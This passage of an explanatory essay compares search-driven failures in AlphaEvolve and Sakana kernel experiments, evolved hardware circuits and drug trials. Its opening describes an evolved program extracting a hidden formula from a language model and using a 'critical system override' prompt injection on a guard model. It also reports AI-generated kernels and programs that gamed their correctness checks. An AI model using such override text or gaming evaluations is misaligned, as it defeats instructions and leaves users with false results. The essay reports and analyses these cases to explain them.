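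Two of their side experiments included language models in the test. In one, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the answer. The model was instructed never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings led it to include the formula in its reply, and the programs that extracted the formula fastest became the best performers. The researchers prevented this by restricting the replies to "yes" and "no".

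The other experiment was a logic puzzle. A program could ask two questions to find a $110 prize behind one of three doors. Cheap language models played the guards. One told the truth, one lied, and one told the truth only about a particular door. AlphaEvolve soon produced a logically perfect strategy, but it earned an average of $83 across the 36 possible arrangements because the models mishandled convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve's output then included a proposal to use prompt injection, which is text that overrides a model's instructions. The final program announced a "critical system override", ordered the guard to tell the truth, and earned the full $110.

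Unlike Feldt's overflow, a message like that last one could also work outside the test, which matters for the hypothesis. Rounding and overflow errors are specific to one simulator, but people use language models in working products. An exploit can work outside the test if the test contains a component that people also rely on elsewhere.

### When an exploit gets past its makers

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", which combined evolution with language models to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside users quickly found that this was wrong, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana then admitted that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting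 how the testing code handled memory. It apologized in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

KernelBench, the public set of tasks that Sakana used, had several weaknesses. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that computes nothing can pass because the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from reused memory. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports cheating kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times and introduces stricter tests. Some of these kernels had hardcoded answers for particular inputs, and *Kernel Contracts* (2026) points out that such kernels can give users wrong results, with no error message, on untested inputs of the same declared type.

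This case is closer to an accident than anything in the 2018 collection, because the exploit reached the public as a finished result. The harm was still small, since anyone with the right chip could time the kernels and the correction came quickly.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two similar failures in a single project, which evolved rules for choosing which stored data a language model should discard when its working memory is full. The evaluator did not check whether programs obeyed the limit on how much data they could keep, and evolution produced one that broke it. In a later run, the researchers rejected the latest winner, from iteration 1,264, as another hack and reported the program from iteration 1,073 instead.

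Evolution can also spread an exploit, because a program with an inflated score becomes a favored parent and passes the trick to its descendants, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains. That paper's system, Vesper, uses a second AI agent to read each candidate's code and exclude suspected exploits from breeding. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve customers to hide the scoring code from the language model and to check winners on data that the search never used. Such precautions take effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

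### The field in figures

Some evolved programs are now in practical use. According to Google Cloud, an evolved scheduling method recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that an evolved circuit design has gone into the company's next generation of AI chips, and that a logistics firm saves more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year with evolved routes. Neither account mentions an accident, but both are company promotional material, which is unlikely to mention one.

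The classic experiments fit the hypothesis, since they involved plenty of search, little contact with the real world, and almost no harm. But the creatures and programs in them also controlled nothing important, which would explain the lack of harm just as well. Newer uses of AlphaEvolve begin to distinguish between these explanations, because programs found by a similar search now run where a fault would matter.

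The table gives typical amounts of search. The figure for Sakana covers many separate tasks because it is the size of the whole archive, as reported in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026).

| Search | Candidates tested | What each test measured | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm in a simulator | Population times generations, such as 300 × 100 = 30,000 | Performance in a simplified world, for Sims over ten simulated seconds | A misleading result, then a patch and a rerun |
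| AlphaEvolve on mathematics | Thousands of programs per run, each able to try millions of constructions | How well a construction satisfies a definition written in code | A false mathematical record until someone checks it |
| Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer | About 30,000 kernels in all | Correct output on chosen inputs, and running time averaged over 2,000 runs | A retracted claim, or wrong results for anyone who used the kernel |
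| AlphaEvolve in Google's infrastructure | Typically thousands of programs per run | Speed or efficiency of code and circuits | Potentially, faults in working data centers or chips |

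## Experiments with circuits evolved on physical hardware

Some researchers have evolved circuits without a simulator, by loading each candidate onto a real chip and measuring what it does. This rules out circuits that rely on a simulator bug, like the overflow that rewarded Feldt's braking programs. The selected circuits can still rely on any physical effect that changes the measurement, including ones that nobody in the laboratory has noticed.

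These experiments usually use a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose many small cells can form different circuits. A file of ones and zeros sets what each cell computes and which neighbors it exchanges signals with. A genetic algorithm can mutate and recombine these files just as it does the numbers that set a simulated robot's gait.

### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first experiment that applied evolution directly to an FPGA's configuration. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. The circuit could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by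 64 array of cells. Many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds.

Configuring the corner of the chip took 1,800 bits, which allows roughly 10^542 different settings. Thompson started with 50 random ones. Each new generation kept the best setting unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. A desktop computer loaded each setting onto the chip, played test tones for five seconds and recorded a score. Over 5,000 generations, the 250,000 tests would take about 14.5 days, which fits the two to three weeks Thompson reports.

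In each test the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, while an instrument called an integrator added up its output voltage. If A is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and B the total for the 10 kHz bursts, the score was:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁A − k₂B |

The score was therefore high when the two tones produced very different average voltages. The vertical bars mean the sign of the difference is ignored, so either tone could be the one that gave 5 volts, and the best circuits swapped the two during the run. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but Thompson needed that difference. When both were set to 1, useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output earned a small score, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and evolution could not progress beyond them. Thompson adjusted the constants until such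 circuits scored zero. An earlier scoring method had also failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so it did not reward small improvements.

The best of the first 50 circuits held its output at 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, though its waveforms were strange. Thompson thought the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The cells of an FPGA are supposed to act as logic gates, but physically they are groups of transistors that amplify so strongly that they normally end up fully on or fully off. Evolution was using the transistors' behavior between those two states. After about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no faults on the oscilloscope.

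### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program held cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each one that way if the score did not drop. Only 32 cells proved necessary, and some of these had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was connected to nothing, yet holding that cell constant badly degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

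A wiring diagram would explain most of what a designed circuit does, but this circuit's diagram left out part of the mechanism. Thompson and Paul Layzell later probed the circuit at length and found that all activity in it stopped within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. When the input went low again, the circuit gave the right answer within 200 nanoseconds, although they could see nothing keeping time. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could reproduce this behavior. Their best guess was that it depended on stray capacitance, a small and unintended store of electric charge somewhere on the chip. They did establish that the unconnected cells fine-tuned delays on nearby signal paths.

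Even this partial understanding was useful for safety. Some circuits behave normally for a long time and then suddenly become erratic, and a five-second test would almost never reveal this. Thompson and Layzell showed that such a failure was very unlikely in this circuit, because each high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit to the same fixed state. Engineers who only want to rule out one particular failure don't need to meet Flint's standard of understanding every piece.

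The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range the chip had experienced during evolution, centered on about 31°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly. Opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening brought the chip down to 23.5°C and caused similar errors with the 1 kHz tone. The circuit's only time reference was the physical behavior of its components, which changes with temperature.

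Moving the design to another 10 by 10 region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was therefore fragile, but most of its failures outside the original conditions were only partial, and further evolution could repair them quickly.

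### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an evolutionary search that made use of the laboratory around it. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without capacitors. The candidates were networks of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in such a network, and early attempts that rewarded only proper oscillation failed. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, to get evolution started.

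Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory that stayed stable enough during the two milliseconds of sampling. Bird and Layzell do not report how many circuits did this. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

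This was specification gaming in the same sense as Sims's falling towers, since the score rewarded a strong output and the circuits produced one. But the circuits did so in a new way, because in a simulation the same lenient score could have rewarded only the kinds of noise a programmer had included.

The successful oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell infer that these circuits needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one order of switching produced and that a tiny disturbance in the power supply could destroy. In earlier experiments, circuits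 had relied on a path to ground through the oscilloscope that was measuring them, and failed when Layzell disconnected it.

Bird and Layzell argue that simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. A programmer has to specify in advance which signals in the environment can affect a simulated circuit and how, and including every possible influence would make the simulation impossibly slow. A simulated circuit therefore cannot acquire a sense its programmer did not provide for. Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that acquired a new sense, which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in 1958. He put electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, where electric current grew threads of iron between them, and rewarded useful behavior with more current. In about half a day the threads came to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

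The argument is convincing about discovering hidden dependencies but weaker about explaining them, because a simulation can confirm a dependency once someone suspects it. For example, when Layzell added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked.

### What physical feedback lets a search use

Human designers avoid such dependencies by leaving most of what their materials can do unused. To design Thompson's circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve coupled equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers instead divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can interact, for example by making every part wait for a shared clock. Evolution needs no such restrictions, but Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, name the large number of trials as its main drawback. Another drawback is that designers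 must trust the whole design process, as Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) points out, and not just the computer's arithmetic.

When circuits are tested on physical hardware, the search can use any physical effect that changes the measurements, including effects nobody has modeled. The winning circuit may therefore rely on conditions that nobody recorded because nobody knew they mattered. For example, careful researchers would record the supply voltage and the chip's model number, but probably not the presence of a soldering iron nearby.

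This supports the part of the hypothesis about AI that richer selecting feedback gives a search more ways to raise its score, including bad ones. It weakens another part, that such feedback is dangerous because solutions found under real conditions keep working outside the test, since these circuits often did not. A test on real hardware shows only how a circuit behaves on that chip, in that room, during those weeks. A circuit that depends on the room can fail elsewhere, just as a program that depends on a simulator's error can fail outside the simulator. It may also fail after it has passed its acceptance tests, which is worse for safety than failing at once.

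### Testing under varied conditions

Thompson's proposed remedy in 1996 was to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward only consistent performance. The chips could run in parallel, so this would take no longer than testing on one. Thompson later evolved the tone detector further on five chips held at the limits of the conditions it was supposed to tolerate, and some robustness emerged in four of five cases.

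*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (Silva and Floriano, 2009) summarizes a fuller version that Thompson and Layzell built in 2000. It tested each design on four chips at once, subtracted points if the output flipped back and forth during a steady tone, and used the worst of the four scores. Instead of evolving a population, the search made three random changes at a time to a single design and undid them if the score fell. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, although nobody could explain exactly how it worked. This time Thompson and Layzell had also supplied a clock, which the evolved design did not have to use. The final circuit did use it, and an ordinary digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behavior exactly, which simulation had failed to do for the 1996 circuit.

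Taking the worst score across chips removes the advantage of tricks that exploit one chip's peculiarities. Suppose, for illustration, that such a trick has a one in ten chance of working on any other chip. If chips differ independently, it has only a one in 10,000 chance of working on all four new chips. A design that follows the normal rules of digital logic works on all of them, so its score doesn't drop.

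The protection covers only conditions that vary between the tests. If four chips were all tested beside the same computer, evolution could still favor a circuit that picks up the computer's radio signals. Somebody therefore has to list the conditions that might matter, which is part of the work that evolution was supposed to avoid. Testing this way also requires more chips and equipment to heat and cool them. Bird and Layzell warn that restricting evolution makes circuits easier to understand but gives up the possible benefits of unconventional ones, such as new kinds of sensor.

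The magazine NASA Tech Briefs described a different remedy in 2004. A logic gate evolved to work at 27°C gave a spurious response that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C, so the researchers evolved another gate for 180°C. A device could hold several such circuits, each for part of the temperature range, but it would need a way to switch between them at the right moment.

### Replications on modern chips

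This line of research nearly stopped when the manufacturer discontinued the chip Thompson used. Makers of later FPGAs kept their file formats secret, so researchers could no longer tell what a given bit did. That changed after 2015, when programmers worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) tested whether chips of the same model still differ enough to matter. They loaded the same simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips, and it ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. They then evolved an oscillator, scoring candidates only on how close the number of pulses in one second came to a target. The winner reached the maximum score even though its pulses came at irregular intervals. When they measured it again later, its frequency was sometimes off by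 as much as 100 Hz.

On two other chips of the same model, the winning circuit produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up. These failures are more severe than those Thompson saw, but they come from one circuit with a different task, so they do not show that evolved circuits are generally more fragile on modern chips.

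*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports successfully repeating the tone-detector experiment on an iCE40. Its method can load more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier approaches. If testing could keep up, the same few weeks would allow about seven more bits of selection by the best-of-N count.

### Searches that left the laboratory

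The best-known evolved hardware to reach real use is the set of antennas on the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which flew in 2006. Jason Lohn and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved the antennas' shape, which resembled a bent paper clip, in software that simulates how a bent wire radiates. When the planned orbit changed, they altered the requirements and evolved a new antenna.

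The simulated search produced a reliable antenna, while searches on real hardware produced circuits that a light bulb could upset. This is partly because a simulator models an idealized antenna rather than one particular piece of wire, so the winning design cannot depend on a quirk of the sample. The physics of radiating wires is also well understood, and engineers built and measured prototypes before the flight, which gave them corrective feedback separate from the scores that had selected the design. Evolved designs aren't always strange. Lohn told Salon that several algorithms had arrived at designs that other inventors had already patented.

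Newer methods use machine learning to speed up this kind of search. Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict how small patterns of metal on a chip would handle high-frequency radio signals. The network is far faster than a full electromagnetic simulation, so a search can try many more patterns, including irregular ones that no engineer would draw. But it is another proxy with its own errors, and Sengupta has warned that such tools can propose arrangements that do not work. The team built chips from some of the designs and measured them.

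Google has used reinforcement learning since about 2020 to place the large blocks of its AI chips. The reward is based on estimates of wire length and crowding, which are proxies for speed and power use. The search has much less freedom than Thompson's, because moving a block does not change what the circuit is supposed to compute, and standard engineering tools check the finished layout. Human designers also confirmed that the circuit change AlphaEvolve found for Google's chips was correct.

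### The field in figures

Thompson's 250,000 tests amount to about 18 bits by the best-of-N count, which again understates the search. The search was still small compared with the training of a neural network. All the physics of the chip could affect the score, but each test yielded only a single number, measured in one place over a few seconds or less.

| Experiment | Amount of search | What each test measured | Performance under other conditions |
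|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | 250,000 tests over two to three weeks | Output voltage during five seconds of tones | About 7% worse in another region of the chip, with brief errors at 23.5°C and 43°C |
| Bird and Layzell's oscillators | 20 runs, 10 of them successful | Strength and frequency of the output over two milliseconds | Frequency up to 30% off with new transistors |
| Whitley and colleagues' oscillator | 100 generations | Number of pulses in one second | No output on two of three other chips |

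None of these circuits controlled anything. Thompson's was connected only to measuring instruments, and it could not damage its own chip, because the chip's one-way connections prevent two outputs from being joined. Fragile circuits were also unlikely to reach a product, since manufacturers need designs that work on every copy they sell. According to Whitley and colleagues, this is why evolution in simulation now dominates the field. Thompson did imagine using the tone detector to decode data sent over a telephone line, where a modest rise in temperature could have corrupted a message.

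## Clinical trials and safety records from drug discovery

Drugs, like evolved circuits, come from a search. The circuits hurt nobody because they controlled nothing, but millions of people take the drugs that the search selects. For decades governments have made companies test these drugs and report what goes wrong, so drug discovery has a long record of accidents, which the experiments with simulators and circuits lack.

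### The pipeline as a search

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Robots mix the protein with a library of compounds and record which ones act on it. According to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* (2026), a traditional screen tests 50,000 to 500,000 compounds and yields a few weak hits that take chemists years to improve. Large companies can screen several million compounds, but this does little to improve the quality of the results.

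Computers can screen far more compounds than laboratory tests can. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (2025) reports that suppliers stock only about 13 million compounds but offer to make more than 70 billion others to order. Docking software estimates how well each molecule would fit the protein, and published docking screens have reached billions of compounds. Increasing the number of candidates from 500,000 to 70 billion would raise the amount of search from about 19 bits to 36. In the bell-curve model, however, the expected top score rises only from about 4.7 standard deviations to 6.7. The larger search finds a better compound only if the computed score's correlation with true value is at least 70% as high as the laboratory test's correlation with true value.

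Chemists then make and test many variants of the best hits, and try the most promising on cells and animals. These tests show whether a molecule reaches the right tissue, how long it stays in the body and what dose poisons a rat or a dog. Only one or a few molecules may go on to human trials. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the usual three phases. In Phase 1, a small number of healthy volunteers generally receive rising doses, mainly to check safety. In Phase 2, researchers look for the right dose and signs of benefit in patients, and in Phase 3 they test the chosen dose in a larger group. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug and keeps collecting reports of harm.

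| Stage | Candidates or people | What the test measures | Usual duration | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library screening | 50,000 to 500,000 compounds, or billions by computer | Action on one protein, or computed fit | Weeks to months | Well over 99% |
| Cell and animal tests | Hundreds or thousands of variants, then one or a few | Potency, absorption, poisoning in animals | Several years | Nearly all variants |
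| Phase 1 | One drug in 20 to 100 people | Safety and dose | One to two years | 35% to 60% |
| Phase 2 | One drug in up to several hundred patients | Signs of benefit, dose, side effects | 6.7 years together with Phase 3 | About 60% |
| Phase 3 | One drug in several hundred to several thousand patients | Benefit and harm against a comparison group | See Phase 2 | About half, including drugs that regulators reject |
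| Use after approval | Thousands to millions of patients | Reports of harm in ordinary care | No fixed end | About 1% withdrawn for safety in the first years |

The failure rates for Phases 1 and 2 are historical averages from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026). The Phase 3 figure follows from the estimate in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) that about 10% of drugs entering Phase 1 win approval. The combined duration of Phases 2 and 3 comes from *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*. Cancer drugs do worse, with less than a 5% chance of getting through all three phases.

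If ten drugs enter human trials for each one that wins approval, those trials supply only about 3.3 bits of selection, compared with 19 or more from the library screen. Drug discovery therefore involves a very large search at one stage and very rich feedback at another. Companies learn from failed trials and design later drugs accordingly, but each round takes years.

### Harm that animal tests missed

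In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates T cells, a kind of immune cell. Its developer hoped it would treat leukemia and autoimmune disease. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, all six men had a violent immune reaction, and several of their organs then failed. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Researchers later found that the T cells that probably caused the reaction in people lack the drug's target in the monkey species tested, so the monkey tests could not have revealed this danger at any dose.

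The second disaster appeared only after repeated doses. BIA 10-2474 blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances, and its maker had tested it on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. More than 80 volunteers in Rennes, France, took single doses or lower repeated doses without serious trouble. In January 2016, six men started taking 50 mg a day. One fell ill after his fifth dose and died a week later, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. Other drugs that block the same enzyme had not injured people this way, so researchers suspected that BIA 10-2474 was also acting on something else in the body. Laboratory work in 2017 showed that it disabled several other enzymes in human cells, but nobody has proved that this caused the injuries.

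Human decisions made both accidents worse. The London staff started the men's infusions only about ten minutes apart, so the first man's symptoms came too late to protect the rest. In Rennes, the clinic gave the other five men another dose the morning after the first man went to hospital. Regulators now expect researchers to give a new drug to one volunteer and wait before they treat the others. This limits how many people a reaction can hurt, even when nobody can predict it.

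### CAST and the failure of a proxy

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumor size, as a proxy for what patients care about, such as living longer. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the clearest case of a surrogate that failed.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many premature heartbeats were about four times as likely to die as other survivors. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these extra beats very effectively. Regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to patients with few or no symptoms because they believed fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. No trial had shown this, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study with 500 patients. The study found no major toxicity but was too small to detect an effect on deaths,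 according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

The full trial began in June 1987 and added a third drug, moricizine, to the other two. DeMets and Friedman describe its design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients had to have had a heart attack and then have at least six premature beats per hour. Each patient first took one or more of the drugs openly, so that doctors could look for one that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 passed this step, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients, all of whom had already done well on the proxy, to either the drug that had worked for them or an identical-looking placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which.

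The table gives the final results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. The counts include a few patients whom doctors revived after cardiac arrest.

| Death or cardiac arrest | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Death from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

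The drugs caused about one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated. After one year, 90% of the drug group and 95% of the placebo group were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Much of the excess in "other heart causes" came from new heart attacks in which the heart could no longer pump enough blood, so triggering fatal rhythms was not the drugs' only harm. The researchers could not explain the mechanism.

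CAST is a medical example of causal Goodhart. Extra heartbeats predicted death, perhaps largely because badly damaged hearts produce more of them, but suppressing the beats did not repair the damage. In CAST, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia than the others, even after adjustment for other risk factors. This was partly because the patients who responded easily were already at lower risk, but a doctor without a placebo group for comparison might have credited the drug for their longer survival.

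Even the trial's planners underestimated the danger. They chose a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit, because they were not trying to prove harm. Before any results came in, the independent board monitoring the data asked for stricter evidence of benefit and added a warning boundary for harm. In September 1988 the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, under coded labels that hid which group was taking the drugs. It judged the numbers too small to act on and did not break the code. Late reports from the clinics changed the September count to 22 and 10. By April 1989 the harm was clear, and the board recommended stopping both drugs after only 15% of the expected deaths had occurred.

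Moricizine continued in a second trial because it worked differently and its few early results were slightly favorable. The second trial also had a comparison group during the first two weeks of treatment. In those weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the comparison group. The original trial had no comparison group during its opening period, when deaths had seemed higher than expected. Its published results probably understate the harm because they exclude anyone who died before random assignment.

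Regulators still use surrogates because trials that measure deaths can take years. The FDA accepts a surrogate for full approval if it is known to predict benefit, and for faster "accelerated" approval if it is "reasonably likely" to do so, as *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains. More than half of drug approvals by the FDA and its European counterpart rely on surrogates, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025). Some surrogates work well. Regulators approved the first AIDS drugs because the drugs raised counts of an immune cell, and later treatments built on them have saved many lives.

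Cancer drugs give more reason for doubt. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* reports that 67% of US cancer-drug approvals from 2008 to 2012 were based on surrogates. After about four and a half years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved this way had either failed to show longer survival or had unknown effects on it. Those with unknown effects may extend survival, and some of the drugs may have relieved symptoms, but patients bear the side effects whether or not a drug helps them.

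### The rule of three

Even a trial that measures the right outcome can miss a rare reaction. If each patient has a probability p of the reaction, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if none of n patients has the reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/n.

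If none of the 3,000 patients treated in a Phase 3 program develops liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could develop liver failure. A company would have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 reaction, and very few companies treat that many before approval.

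Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no hint that encainide and flecainide were dangerous. The rule of three does not explain this, because the excess risk in CAST was nearly 5 in 100, about 50 times what the rule allows for a database of that size. One likely reason the databases missed the danger is that heart patients often die of heart disease, so an extra death looks ordinary unless there is a similar group without the drug for comparison. The rule only covers reactions that doctors would recognize when they saw them. CAST revealed the harm with about 730 patients on the two drugs because it had a placebo group.

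### Harm that appears after approval

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller that caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. It went on sale in the United States in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, heart attacks were several times as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true. A later trial of about 2,600 patients compared rofecoxib with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

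In that trial the drug added about 0.7 events per 100 patients per year. A family doctor with 20 patients on rofecoxib would expect one extra event in about seven years and could not tell it from the rest. A million patients would have about 7,000 extra events in a year, and tens of millions of people had taken the drug worldwide. After the public outcry, the US Congress ordered better monitoring in 2007, and the FDA launched Sentinel the next year to look for such patterns in health-care data, as *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes.

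The thalidomide disaster happened before most of these safeguards existed. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for insomnia and nausea. Adults tolerated it well, even in overdose. More than 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs or other defects before countries began removing it from sale in late 1961. Common laboratory rodents are largely resistant to this effect, and the drug's makers had not properly tested it in pregnancy. The United States escaped most of the harm because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, and other countries also tightened their rules.

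Estimating how often approved drugs turn out to have safety problems requires counting the drugs that caused no trouble as well as the disasters. Nicholas Downing and colleagues did this in a 2017 study that followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Janet Fricker reports in ecancer that these drugs had 123 safety events by February 2017: three withdrawals (1.4% of the drugs), 61 boxed warnings, which are the strongest kind on a US drug label, and 59 safety announcements. About 31% of the drugs had at least one event within ten years, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) cites an older estimate, which excludes safety announcements, of a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years.

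Drugs approved faster seem to have more safety problems that are found only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports that of 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, usually an addition to the label, and two left the market for safety reasons. The 69% is not comparable with Downing's 31% because it includes milder warnings. Cancer drugs are also more toxic than most drugs, and the patients who take them are sicker.

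Worldwide counts of withdrawn drugs are larger, but they come without a total number of marketed drugs to compare them with. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found 462 products that at least one country withdrew, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. Deaths were among the reasons for withdrawal in 114 cases. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of the reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. Regulators relied on case reports by individual doctors in 71% of cases and on randomized trials in only 6%. Only 43 products left the market everywhere and 179 did so in just one country, so patients elsewhere may have kept taking a drug that one regulator considered too dangerous.

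A newer count, *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often because better drugs had replaced them. The boundary between the groups is blurred, since Bindel and Seifert count rofecoxib as an FDA withdrawal although Merck removed it. They also warn that popular drugs on the list are not necessarily more toxic, because wide use gives a side effect more chances to appear.

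### What limits the damage

Staged testing keeps most failures small. The drug TGN1412 injured six trial volunteers, but a drug with the same fault could have injured thousands if it had reached the whole market. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work.

Drug trials are also more reliable because a molecule does not adapt to its test. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly elsewhere, but the tablet in a Phase 3 trial is chemically the same as the one in the pharmacy. If its effects differ after approval, the cause is the patients, the dose or the other drugs they take, all of which researchers can study. Developers can still select a drug because it improves a misleading surrogate, as CAST showed, but the molecule does not change to score better on that surrogate after chemists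 have made it.

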